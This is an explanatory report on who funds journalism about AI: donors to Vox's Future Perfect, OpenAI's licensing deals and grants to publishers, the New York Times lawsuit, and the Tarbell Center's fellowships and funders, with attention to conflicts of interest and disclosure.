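# Who pays for AI journalism: donors to Vox's Future Perfect, OpenAI's deals with publishers, and the Tarbell Center

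## Donors and a news section: Vox's Future Perfect from 2018

People and companies with a stake in artificial intelligence pay for part of the journalism about it. Foundations and wealthy donors who think advanced AI may be dangerous give money to news sections and individual reporters, and AI companies pay publishers to use their articles. Future Perfect, a section of the American news site Vox, is an early example of this kind of donor funding. It opened in October 2018 with a foundation grant, and its founders chose its subjects based on effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a grave risk.

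Newsrooms take outside money because they don't have enough of their own. Even Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed*, a December 2022 attack on rich patrons of the press, concedes that one can hardly blame a news organisation for accepting money where it can get it. A donor may fund a whole section or series through a grant, or pay the salary of one reporter who works in a newsroom for a fixed period (a placement). An AI company may sign a licensing deal, which means it pays a publisher to train its models on the publisher's articles, show the articles in answers, or both. Vox Media, Vox's parent company, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI.

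All of these create a conflict of interest, which is a tie that gives a journalist, newsroom or funder a reason to favour one side of a story, whether or not it changes the story. The usual protection is a firewall, a rule that those who provide the money have no say in which stories editors assign, how reporters write them or whether they run. The Fuller Project's *Policy on editorial independence* is typical and follows standards from the Institute for Nonprofit News, an American association of newsrooms. Many newsrooms add a disclosure, a note in or beside a story that names a financial tie between its subject and those who paid for it. The Examination's *Policies* keep funders out of its coverage decisions and commit it to naming every donor of $5,000 or more.

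Even when a firewall keeps a funder from seeing drafts, the funder has still chosen which subject gets a staff, and can stop paying. Scalawag, an American newsroom, was expecting the last $425,000 of a $575,000 grant when the funder announced on a call that the money would not come. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the only explanation was that Scalawag had failed a "compliance review". An editor who has heard of such a case can become cautious without any pressure from a donor. Disclosure is an even weaker safeguard, because readers learn that a tie exists but have to guess how it affected the coverage.

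Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and their causes include malaria and factory farming as well as AI. Fortune (2022) linked their giving to utilitarian philosophy, which seeks the greatest benefit for the most people. Wenar (2024) pointed out in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has spent heavily on the movement's causes. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give their fortune away through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Much of its work is unrelated to AI. What it announced as its largest grant ever, $276 million given jointly with the charity evaluator GiveWell, pays for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But its staff also look for founders to build new AI safety institutions, so it has an interest in how seriously the public takes the dangers of AI.

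### The launch and the donors

The Rockefeller Foundation funded the launch of Future Perfect, giving Vox $380,000 over 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). Dylan Matthews, a senior correspondent who had written for Vox about donating a kidney to a stranger, led the section with the policy editor Elbert Ventura. Abby Higgins and Kelsey Piper joined Matthews as writers, and two more staff handled a podcast and a newsletter.

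Matthews told Nieman Lab that traditional news sections gave too little coverage to some subjects with large effects on people, such as animal welfare, and that the "lens" of effective altruism was a good way to reach these subjects. On its first day, the section published an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of ways out of extreme poverty and a piece on epidemics. Piper and a later colleague, Sigal Samuel, made AI a regular subject.

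Rockefeller's spokesman, Matt Herrick, explained the gift by saying that new people and organisations with wealth were making big bets on reducing poverty, and that Vox would explore the social impact of those efforts. A philanthropic foundation was therefore paying for journalism about philanthropy, an awkwardness the staff did not avoid. In a talk on the section's first year, Piper described a podcast season about how donors shape the movements they give to, "for good and sometimes for ill".

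A series of lesser-known donors followed Rockefeller. The list below follows the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Future Perfect*, which draws on Vox's acknowledgements. The amounts come from Nieman Lab and Defector.

| Donor | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | 2018–2019 | $380,000 |
| James McClave | 2020 | not given |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | from 2020 | not given |
| BEMC Foundation | 2021–2023 | not given |
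| Building a Stronger Future (Bankman-Fried family) | awarded August 2022 | $200,000 |

The section grew over the same years, from four staff in November 2021 to eight a month later and nine by August 2022, after Vox advertised three one-year fellowships.

In its ethics guidelines, Vox (2026) lists philanthropic grants, advertising and membership as sources of revenue. It says that none of them influences its journalists' work and that it will not remove an article at a funder's direction. On Piper's author page, Vox added that the section's editors make their decisions separately from fundraising. Writers may cover organisations they have personally donated to, and Vox promises to disclose this where relevant.

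Vox's guidelines promise disclosure when it writes about "a company" with which it has a "current" grant or investment relationship. Read literally, this leaves out donors whose grants have ended, and stories about a donor's favourite cause that don't mention the donor. It arguably also leaves out foundations and rich individuals, the donors who have paid for Future Perfect. Vox also promises to disclose conflicts of interest "when editorially appropriate", which leaves much to the editor's judgment in each case. In practice, the section's writers have disclosed more than the literal rule requires, including in their most embarrassing case.

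### The Bankman-Fried grant

Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the best-known effective altruists. Táíwò and Stein write in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that he was a student when William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, pitched him on "earning to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to donate it. His wealth was once estimated at $22 billion or more, and *Fortune* reported that he had committed to giving all of it away. Some of it went to newsrooms through Building a Stronger Future, a foundation he ran with his brother Gabe.

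In August 2022 the foundation awarded Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project in 2023. FTX collapsed that November with billions of dollars of customers' deposits apparently gone, and Vox paused the project. The following month, in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), Matthews gave the amount of the grant and explained that under its terms the section owned its content and kept its editorial independence. He wrote that the staff were discussing what to do with the money. He argued that simply returning it might not get it to the victims, and that the core question was "What’s the best way to do good with it?"

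The money may have belonged to somebody else, and Defector asked Vox who was deciding what "doing good" meant. On 19 December, a Vox spokesperson replied that the section had spent $14,000 before news of the bankruptcy and that the rest, $186,000, was on hold. The spokesperson said Future Perfect intended to give the balance to a restitution fund "if and when" one existed.

Other newsrooms had taken far more. ProPublica (2022), the nonprofit investigative newsroom, had announced $5 million over three years from the same foundation. That December it decided to return what it had received, and Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported that the two remaining payments would not be made. Returning the money was the cleaner solution, though Matthews had a fair point about where it might end up. Vox did better on disclosure than The Intercept, which had received $500,000 of a promised $4 million. On 11 November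 The Intercept ran a story that described Bankman-Fried's political spending but didn't mention the grant. Its spokesperson later told Defector that the omission was a mistake.

Piper, one of the section's writers, interviewed Bankman-Fried over Zoom for a profile in the summer of 2022, the same season his foundation awarded the section money. This was a conflict of interest, whatever she wrote. After FTX collapsed, she contacted him again, he replied by direct message on Twitter, and she published the exchange in Vox's *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself*. Critics immediately took his dismissive remarks about ethics as confirmation that effective altruism was a sham, according to the New Yorker article *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*. Matthews opened his own piece by saying he had many reasons to be furious at Bankman-Fried, and blamed him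 for losing at least $1 billion in client funds.

The $200,000 clearly didn't buy Bankman-Fried protection in those two articles. But by mid-November 2022 he had nothing left to give and no reputation to defend, so Vox's coverage from that summer is a better test of influence. The evidence against Vox from that period is thin. The media critic Adam Johnson, writing in December 2025 for The Real News Network, counted Bankman-Fried among several billionaires about whom Vox had run "sycophantic" write-ups, but he quoted none of them. Vox's failure to spot the fraud is also poor evidence of influence, since FTX's customers missed it too, even with their savings at stake.

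### Whether the section can judge the movement

Beyond the complaint about a single grant, critics argue that a section built on a movement's ideas and paid for by donors close to that movement will never judge it properly. Defector's writer thought Matthews's December article claimed to be about effective altruism's errors but defended the movement and its assumptions. Táíwò and Stein did not write about Vox, but their warning that the movement could become "a lab and playground for wealthy donors" adds to this concern, because a newsroom that borrows the movement's priorities may also borrow its donors' priorities. At the launch, Piper thought the section might plausibly lead to substantial growth of the movement, but she insisted that it did not represent the movement.

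The writers answer that donors do not choose stories, and point to what they have published. They seem to be right on the first point, since neither Defector nor Johnson names a story that a donor ordered, changed or stopped. Defector dismissed the idea that Bankman-Fried had bought anyone's loyalty, and objected instead to an economic system in which newsrooms depend on the very rich. The donor list also only partly fits the critics' description. Rockefeller, which gave the largest known sum, was an old general-purpose foundation with no special tie to effective altruism.

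Matthews's article is harder to count for or against the critics. He blamed the movement's culture, which he called immature and myopic, and wrote that it desperately needed to grow up. But he said that earning to give, billionaire money and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now) were not the problem in themselves. The section did publish a severe judgement of the movement, so the strong version of the critics' claim is false. A weaker version holds, because the judgement came from someone who shared the movement's basic premises, and donors had funded a section organised around those premises. A firewall could not have changed that, because donors chose to fund the section before it published any story.

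Animal Charity Evaluators is a more ordinary test case than Bankman-Fried, and perhaps a better one. This California nonprofit recommends animal charities to donors, and it has funded some of Future Perfect's work since 2020. Vox's *Want to help animals?* (2025) presented the group's latest recommendations as a guide to where readers should donate. It disclosed the funding in the second paragraph, without giving the amount, so readers knew that the section was passing on its own funder's advice. No disclosure could show whether the section would have chosen the same evaluator without the funding, though it might well have, given its writers' interests.

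Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is not among the section's listed donors, but the two share a similar outlook. Open Philanthropy's *In the News* page, which collected selected coverage of its work and grantees, included several Vox articles, among them one headlined "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity". In December 2025 Coefficient Giving told its newsletter readers that Vox had covered its change of name and had put one of its researchers on the Future Perfect 25, the section's list of notable people. A grantmaker is naturally pleased when a newsroom shares its concerns, and that is no sign of payment. Some critics worry more about shared ideas than about donations, perhaps because newsrooms have no standard wording for disclosing shared ideas.

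Johnson was criticizing another Vox project, whose donor has interests aligned with the industry's. In December 2025 Vox announced The Case for Growth, a series funded entirely by the billionaire John Arnold's foundation. Arnold sits on Meta's board and has said that the company probably wanted his knowledge of energy, which its AI data centres need in vast amounts. The series promotes faster building and cheaper power. Bryan Walsh, the Vox editorial director whose responsibilities include Future Perfect, wrote articles for it on growth and on what AI could do for scientific research. Vox names the funder at the end of every article. Johnson credited Vox for this in the article, which Radio Free reprinted as *How Vox’s new Silicon Valley-funded ‘Abundance’ vertical* (2025), but argued that readers also need to know what Arnold and Meta stand to gain.

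He is right about the disclosure, because readers learn very little from a foundation's name unless someone explains what its founder does for a living. His case about the coverage is weaker. He shows that the articles suit Arnold's interests, but offers no evidence that Arnold was involved in them or that Walsh would have written anything different for another funder.

### The section in 2026

Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's holding company, completed its purchase of Vox, New York Magazine and the Vox Media Podcast Network in July 2026 and runs them under the Vox Media name. The Verge, a technology site where the Tarbell Center has paid for fellows, used to belong to the same company as Vox. Penske Media acquired it along with other brands in a separate deal, which Knapp (2026) reported in June in *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*.

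Under the new owner, Vox still accepts money from foundations, individual philanthropists and paying members. Its guidelines name no donors and refer readers to a separate page on funding. Vox named Animal Charity Evaluators as the funder in the December 2025 article. Walsh oversees the section, and Kenny Torrella, who was already on the staff in 2021, writes about factory farming and the future of meat.

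*Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition* (Katz, 2026) reports that Vox laid off four employees in August 2026 and that a source said the layoffs were unrelated to the sale. Swati Sharma, the editor-in-chief, told staff that Vox would focus on changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. The list does not include effective altruism, though AI could fit under at least two of the topics.

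## OpenAI's payments to publishers from 2023

In May 2024, while grants were still paying for part of Future Perfect, Vox's parent company signed a licensing deal with OpenAI. OpenAI had started paying publishers in July 2023, and by late 2026 it had signed deals with more than twenty. A licensing deal pays the publisher as a whole, so no reporter's job depends on it as directly as a grant-funded job depends on a donor. But the largest deals are worth far more than any grant Future Perfect is known to have received, and the publisher's reporters have to cover the company that is paying it.

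### What OpenAI buys

According to Digiday, OpenAI trains on publishers' past articles, often including paywalled ones. It shows current articles in ChatGPT, usually as summaries or extracts with a link. Besides money, publishers usually get OpenAI's software. When the Guardian signed in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the newspaper would adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to businesses, across the company. Some publishers also receive prepaid credits for using OpenAI's technology.

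A publisher has more leverage over ChatGPT's use of its new articles than over a model's training on its archive. ChatGPT needs a constant supply of new articles to answer questions about the news, and a publisher can stop supplying them. It is much harder to withdraw an archive from a model that has already learned from it. Digiday's *The pros and cons of publishers’ AI licensing deals* raised the question of what leverage a publisher would have at renewal once OpenAI had trained on decades of its work.

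### The first deals

None of the five publishers below announced a price. The deal lengths and Axel Springer's price come from Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a public relations agency's tracker based largely on press reports.

| Publisher | Announced | What OpenAI may use | Length | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press (AP) | 13 July 2023 | part of the text archive | two years | not disclosed |
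| Axel Springer | 13 December 2023 | articles, for training and for answers in ChatGPT | three years | about $13 million a year, according to the press |
| News Corp | 22 May 2024 | current and archived articles from its news titles | five years, according to the press | over $250 million in total, according to the press |
| The Atlantic | 29 May 2024 | articles, for training and for display in ChatGPT | "multi-year" | not disclosed |
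| Vox Media | 29 May 2024 | articles, for training and for display in ChatGPT | "multi-year" | not disclosed |

AP, the American news agency, was among the first news organisations to sign a deal with an AI company. Technology companies have since become important customers. AP's revenue from them grew by 200% in four years, according to a Fortune (2026) article about AP offering buyouts to its newspaper journalists.

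Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico, Business Insider and Bild, signed a deal that left it free to sell to OpenAI's rivals. Fortune (2023) reported that the company's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, talked about hiring more investigative reporters.

The News Corp agreement was the largest. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, called it "the beginning of a beautiful friendship" in OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal was worth $250 million. The Japan Times (2024) noted that this figure included credits as well as cash, so News Corp will receive less than $250 million in cash.

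A week later OpenAI announced the deals with The Atlantic and Vox Media. The Verge, which Vox Media then owned, reported on its parent's deal and wrote that OpenAI was signing publishers to secure training data and avoid copyright lawsuits. Other publishers that have signed with OpenAI include the Financial Times, Le Monde, Prisa Media, Dotdash Meredith, Condé Nast, Hearst, Axios, the Guardian and The Washington Post.

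### How much a publisher depends on the money

Spread over five years, $250 million is $50 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of News Corp's revenue of about $10.1 billion in the year to June 2024. That revenue includes books, property listings and Australian pay television, which the deal with OpenAI doesn't cover. News Corp's newspapers and Dow Jones, the division that publishes The Wall Street Journal, brought in around $4.4 billion, and OpenAI's payments equal 1.1% of that.

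Dotdash Meredith, the magazine publisher now called People Inc., gets roughly $16 million a year from OpenAI. Willison (2025) calculated that this is also about 1% of the company's expected revenue of more than $1.5 billion.

No publisher would close if it lost 1% of its revenue. But Willison also pointed out that OpenAI is almost certainly paying for articles the publisher was producing anyway, so most of the fee is profit. News Corp's operating earnings before depreciation were about $1.5 billion that year, and $50 million is around 3% of that. Licensing income is also growing while other income shrinks. Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain* described licensing as a rare bright spot in the results for early 2026, mainly because of deals with Meta. An executive would certainly notice if OpenAI didn't renew, but that doesn't mean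 an editor would soften a story.

### Objections from staff and critics

Journalists at The Atlantic and Vox Media objected as soon as the deals became public. Vox Media's union complained that management had told members about the deal without warning, and expressed serious concerns about the effect on their work and about the ethics and environmental impact of generative AI. Unionised staff at The Atlantic said they were "deeply troubled" by an opaque agreement and wanted to know exactly what management had licensed. On the day of the announcement, The Atlantic published an article by one of its editors, Damon Beres, headlined "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI".

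These complaints were mostly about secrecy and the use of the journalists' work, and less about pressure on coverage. Management defended the deals mainly on business grounds. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, expected AI search to become one of the main ways people find things on the web. Jim Bankoff of Vox Media said the agreement would protect and increase the value of the company's work.

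Both publishers relied on the separation of their business and editorial sides to protect their coverage. In its stories about OpenAI, Vox began telling readers that Vox Media was one of several publishers with a partnership agreement and that its reporting remained editorially independent. The Atlantic also disclosed its partnership. These disclosures are better than none, but they omit how much OpenAI paid, and readers can't judge a conflict of interest very well without knowing whether it is worth $1 million or $50 million.

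Jessica Lessin, who founded the technology news site The Information, criticized these deals in The Atlantic a few days before that magazine's own deal. "These deals amount to settling without litigation," she wrote, accusing publishers of trading their credibility for a little cash from companies building products to replace them. Her first point has held up fairly well. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI in August 2025 and ended the suit by signing a commercial agreement. The charge about credibility is harder to prove because it depends on what the newsrooms published afterward.

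### Vox and the exit agreements

Vox published its most damaging reporting on OpenAI just before its owner's deal with the company. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Future Perfect revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth a lot of money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. On 22 May Piper published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. OpenAI then began releasing former employees from the agreements.

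Vox Media announced its deal with OpenAI on 29 May, twelve days after the first article. Such contracts take time to negotiate, so the business side was very probably in talks with OpenAI while Piper was working on the story. Either the editors didn't know about the talks or they knew and published anyway, and in both cases the firewall between the business and editorial sides held.

Piper wrote on Twitter that she was frustrated that the company hadn't consulted its writers. She added that her editor-in-chief had promised her in writing that nobody would interfere with such coverage, and said she would quit if this turned out to be false. That September her colleague Sigal Samuel published "OpenAI as we knew it is dead", a harsh article about OpenAI's plan to drop its nonprofit structure, with the disclosure attached.

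This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't buy silence from Vox. It is weaker evidence against less visible effects, such as an editor never assigning a story. Future Perfect was also unusually hard to pressure, since its writers had covered the dangers of AI for years and donors were paying for part of the section.

### Comparing outlets with and without deals

A better test would compare how coverage of OpenAI changed at publishers after they signed with how it changed at publishers that never signed. But the second group includes The New York Times, which has its own conflict of interest because it sued OpenAI in December 2023. The Times discloses the lawsuit in its stories about the company. If the Times were tougher on OpenAI than The Wall Street Journal, the licensing money or the lawsuit might explain the difference.

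Press Ranger and OtterlyAI compared licensed and unlicensed publishers in 2026, though they measured how often ChatGPT cited the publishers, not how the publishers covered OpenAI. They matched 129.3 million citations across seven AI platforms. In June, news pages from publishers with OpenAI deals averaged 10.2 ChatGPT citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for other publishers' pages. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, cautioned that the deals may not be the cause. OpenAI tends to sign large, well-known publishers, which ChatGPT might cite more often anyway. But publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no comparable advantage on those companies' platforms. If the deals do bring more citations, a publisher that falls out with OpenAI could lose readers as well as the fee.

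### Gifts to journalism

OpenAI also gives money to journalism without licensing anything in return. In 2023 it announced a $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms. By October 2024, 13 of them, including The Marshall Project and The City, had received money for experiments with AI.

That month OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that owns The Philadelphia Inquirer, in a programme worth up to $10 million. Each company promised $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits, according to OpenAI (2024). The cash paid for a two-year AI fellow at each chosen newsroom. Nieman Lab noted that OpenAI would get no direct access to the newsrooms' archives.

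In September 2026 OpenAI added another $10 million to the Lenfest AI fellowships on its own, again half in credits. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that Microsoft hadn't decided whether to continue once its current funding ends in 2027.

These gifts pay for newsrooms to use AI, not to report on it. The fellows are engineers, and their best-known product is Dewey, a chatbot that searches the Inquirer's archives. The Inquirer has also processed more than 270,000 old images at about five cents each, or around $13,500 in total, which its technology chief was happy to cover with credits. The credits also suit OpenAI, since they cost it less than cash and give newsrooms a reason to build on its products. A paper that has built on those products might find it awkward to stop using them, but this commercial tie probably has only a weak influence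 on what its reporters write.

Despite the gifts, The Seattle Times and Newsday, two of the first five newsrooms in the Lenfest programme, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in September 2026 for copying their articles.

OpenAI has paid for reporters at least once. Its three-year deal with Axios in January 2025 included money to open four local newsrooms, in cities such as Pittsburgh and Boulder, according to Briefly's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*. In April 2026 it formed a much closer tie than its licensing deals with newspapers had created, by buying TBPN, a daily talk show about technology whose guests had included Altman. One of the hosts said on air that Altman had invested in his first company, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

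### The deals in late 2026

Some of the early contracts have reached the end of their terms. AP's two-year deal would have expired in July 2025. In 2026, AP and OpenAI announced a deal covering election data through 2029, which MediaPost's *OpenAI, AP Political Data-Licensing Deal Signals Possible New Service* called an expanded deal. Future, the British owner of PC Gamer and GamesRadar+, renewed its partnership in December 2026. *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership* (Kerr, 2026) reports that Future was cutting jobs when it renewed and will give ChatGPT Enterprise to all its staff.

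Axel Springer's three-year deal with OpenAI ends this month, and Everything-PR's tracker, last updated on 26 November, listed no renewal. The News Corp deal should run until 2029. Vox Media's deal covered Vox, The Verge and New York Magazine, which are now split between two owners.

OpenAI is still signing new publishers, though the reported prices are lower than before. In September 2026 it signed two Indian newspaper groups for a reported $3 million to $5 million a year, and in November it signed Le Figaro's publisher and the media division of the luxury group LVMH. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, thought the big agreements were slowing down. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, said in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that training is becoming a smaller part of these deals. OpenAI's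 announcement of the Figaro partnership fits this, since it describes summaries, excerpts and links.

### The New York Times lawsuit

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft two weeks after Axel Springer signed, saying the companies had copied millions of its articles without permission. OpenAI's defence is fair use, an American legal rule that allows some copying of protected work without the owner's consent. In a speech in June 2026, the Times's publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, accused technology companies of "brazen theft" and urged other publishers to resist together. According to The New Republic's *Big Tech Is a Thief and a Liar*, he said the Times had spent $20 million on such lawsuits.

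The Times is willing to license its articles. Amazon pays it a reported $20 million to $25 million a year for them, so one year's fees would roughly cover those legal costs. News Corp is also suing one AI company, the search firm Perplexity, while licensing to another, OpenAI.

Both sides have asked the judge to decide the fair use question without a trial, and by early November 2026 he had not ruled. The US government has taken OpenAI's side on training. The Times and the other news plaintiffs claim infringement of 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). US law normally sets a minimum of $750 in damages per infringed work when the owner claims a fixed sum, so a complete victory could cost $8.1 billion if the court counted every article separately, more than thirty times the reported value of the News Corp deal.

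The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither party. It argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If the judge agreed, OpenAI would have little reason to keep paying for training, but publishers could still charge for what ChatGPT shows its users.

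## The Tarbell Center's fellowships and grants, and who funds them

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit in San Francisco, pays for reporters who cover companies including OpenAI, whose own gifts to newsrooms mostly pay for engineers. In September 2025, Tarbell told potential donors that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years and might endanger society as a whole. It said newsrooms would probably fail to cover this urgently enough, partly because many journalists were sceptical. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team of reporters who understood these risks deeply.

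### Origins

The fellowship began in 2022 as a project of Training for Good, a charity that prepared people for careers in policy and journalism. Cillian Crosson, a co-founder of the charity, set up the fellowship and is still Tarbell's executive director. At first it was for journalists interested in subjects such as global poverty and existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, but by 2023 it was mainly about AI. Crosson, writing as Cillian_ (2023), reported in *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* that more than 950 people applied and seven became fellows in 2023. Three of them went to Time.

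Before it had its own charitable status, Tarbell operated under the Training for Good name through Players Philanthropy Fund, a Maryland charity that receives donations for smaller projects, according to *Tarbell*, a fundraising page on Every.org. It is now an independent American charity with a staff of 12. Its managers come from journalism and AI safety. The partnerships director, Leah Harrison, spent more than two decades at Bloomberg, and the operations director, Sawyer Bernath, used to run the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academics.

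### How a fellowship works

A fellowship lasts about a year, and selection takes six months. Applications for 2027–28 closed on 22 November 2026. In the previous round, applicants sent one to three writing samples and then did a timed writing task of two to four hours, according to Mediabistro's copy of the job advertisement, *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship*. This time the work test runs through December and January. Tarbell interviews candidates in January and February, newsrooms interview them in February and March, and successful candidates hear in late March.

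The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page describes three months of full-time training starting in June. Fellows study AI and journalism remotely, with guest lectures and graded assignments, then meet for a week-long summit in August. From September to May they work as reporters in a newsroom, and some stay for another year.

Tarbell interviews applicants first, and newsrooms then choose from the candidates it has approved. During the placement, the host newsroom assigns and edits the fellow's work, and Tarbell pays the fellow's salary.

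Tarbell promises on its website to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. But for at least one year, it openly sought fellows who shared its donors' concern about AI. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, which it posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, described the ideal applicants as people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". Reporters can have that concern and still cover AI fairly. The next year's post on the forum, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, asked for people who were "thinking deeply about the implications" of AI, and the current page asks only for an interest in covering it.

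### Cohorts, pay and host newsrooms

| Fellowship starting in | Fellows | Pay offered | Pay for senior fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | up to $50,000 | none offered |
| 2024 | not given | $35,000–$50,000 | none offered |
| 2025 | 16 | up to $50,000, later $70,000 | none offered |
| 2026 | 20 planned | $60,000–$80,000 | $90,000–$110,000 |
| 2027 | not given | $75,000–$120,000 | $115,000–$135,000 |

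The lowest salary for 2027–28 is 50% higher than the highest stipend Tarbell first advertised for 2025. Tarbell designed the early fellowships for beginners, and in 2024 it advertised newsroom experience as desirable but not essential. It now reserves its best-paid places for people with at least seven years of professional experience. They are more useful to a newsroom from the first day, and probably harder for an outside funder to influence.

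Tarbell's lists of hosts have included Time, MIT Technology Review, The Information, The Guardian, Bloomberg, NBC News, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and the South China Morning Post, as well as smaller publications such as Lawfare and the newsletter Platformer. By autumn 2026 its partners also included CBS News, NPR, CNBC, USA Today, Fortune, TechCrunch and Science.

Some of these newsrooms are also connected to OpenAI. The Guardian has a licensing deal with the company, and The Verge's owner had one when Tarbell named the site as a host for 2025. The Seattle Times, another partner, is suing OpenAI after receiving money from it through the Lenfest programme. A reader of a fellow's article about OpenAI might need to know about two or three financial ties, which could bias the article in different directions.

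### Reporting grants and residencies

Tarbell also pays for individual stories, through grants of $1,000 to $20,000 to freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). The June 2026 round covered AI companies, politics, government and military uses, jobs, China, and articles explaining the technology.

A panel of journalists judges the applications. The listings site Creative Writing News called the panel independent and named five members, but three of them have other ties to Tarbell. Shakeel Hashim edits Tarbell's own publication, Transformer. Timothy B. Lee edits Understanding AI and Casey Newton founded Platformer, and Tarbell named both newsletters as hosts for 2025. Tarbell could still find judges with no other ties to it, although some overlap is hard to avoid because, by its own past estimate, there were only a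 few dozen full-time AI reporters.

The residencies give senior writers time for longer projects. Nathaniel Popper, formerly of The New York Times, spent six months researching AI before joining Bloomberg as an editor. Yi-Ling Liu, a former China editor at Rest of World, covered AI in China during a 2025 residency. Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, became a resident in 2024 and stayed on to build Transformer.

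### Transformer

Transformer is a publication about AI for people in government and industry. It had more than 6,000 subscribers in September 2025, when Tarbell hoped to reach 40,000 with a staff of five. Its weekly briefing covers politics and technology. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that a political fund backed by AI investors had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Hashim had earlier said the fund aimed to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation."

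Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states as a core view that AI may be about to reshape society and may pose large risks, though Transformer doesn't claim to know how likely this is. It names Coefficient Giving as the main funder. Funders don't choose or review stories. Transformer is editorially independent of Tarbell, its publisher, and takes no advertising. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover or in funds that specialise in AI, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company.

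Disclosure is the weak point. Transformer promises to tell readers when it reports on a funder or interviews a funder's employee. Like Vox's rule, this doesn't cover articles about a funder's causes that don't mention the funder. Such articles must be common, since Coefficient Giving funds many AI safety groups. The general statement of funding and views helps only readers who look for it.

### The $10 million fund

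In October 2026 Tarbell began offering money to whole newsrooms. Tani (2026) broke the news for Semafor in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, describing Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement". A year earlier Tarbell had planned a $500,000 pilot. It now intends to give out at least $10 million by the end of 2027, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $500,000, with larger sums for a few projects. Newsrooms can use the money for reporting teams, investigative units, new sections or series. Applications for the current round close on 11 December.

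*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) describes the first two grants, both of which involve NPR, the American public radio network. NPR's Power and Influence team receives $250,000 to cover AI, politics and money. At Tarbell's rates, that would pay two senior fellows. The other grant, of $480,000, goes to "Machine Gods", a twice-weekly video show that Newton and Kevin Roose, the former hosts of the podcast "Hard Fork", make in partnership with NPR.

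Newton has been a judge for Tarbell's reporting grants, the founder of a host newsroom and the co-host of a show that Tarbell funds. There is no sign that he had any part in awarding the $480,000. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell through Platformer and that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions. Roose's account is useful, but his new show depends partly on Tarbell's money.

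Abu-Fadel also put Tarbell's previous giving at about $400,000 over four years. That total can't include the fellowships, because 16 stipends of $50,000 would cost $800,000 in a single year. It probably covers only reporting grants, but even then it looks low, since Tarbell planned to award $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025 alone.

### Who funds Tarbell

Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, runs a database of AI safety grants called Trace. The database's entry on Tarbell, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists a total of $25,993,457 from 11 funders since 2022.

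| Funder | Dates | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | from 2023 | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024–2026 | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | October 2022 | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven smaller donors | to 2026 | $39,193 | under 1% |

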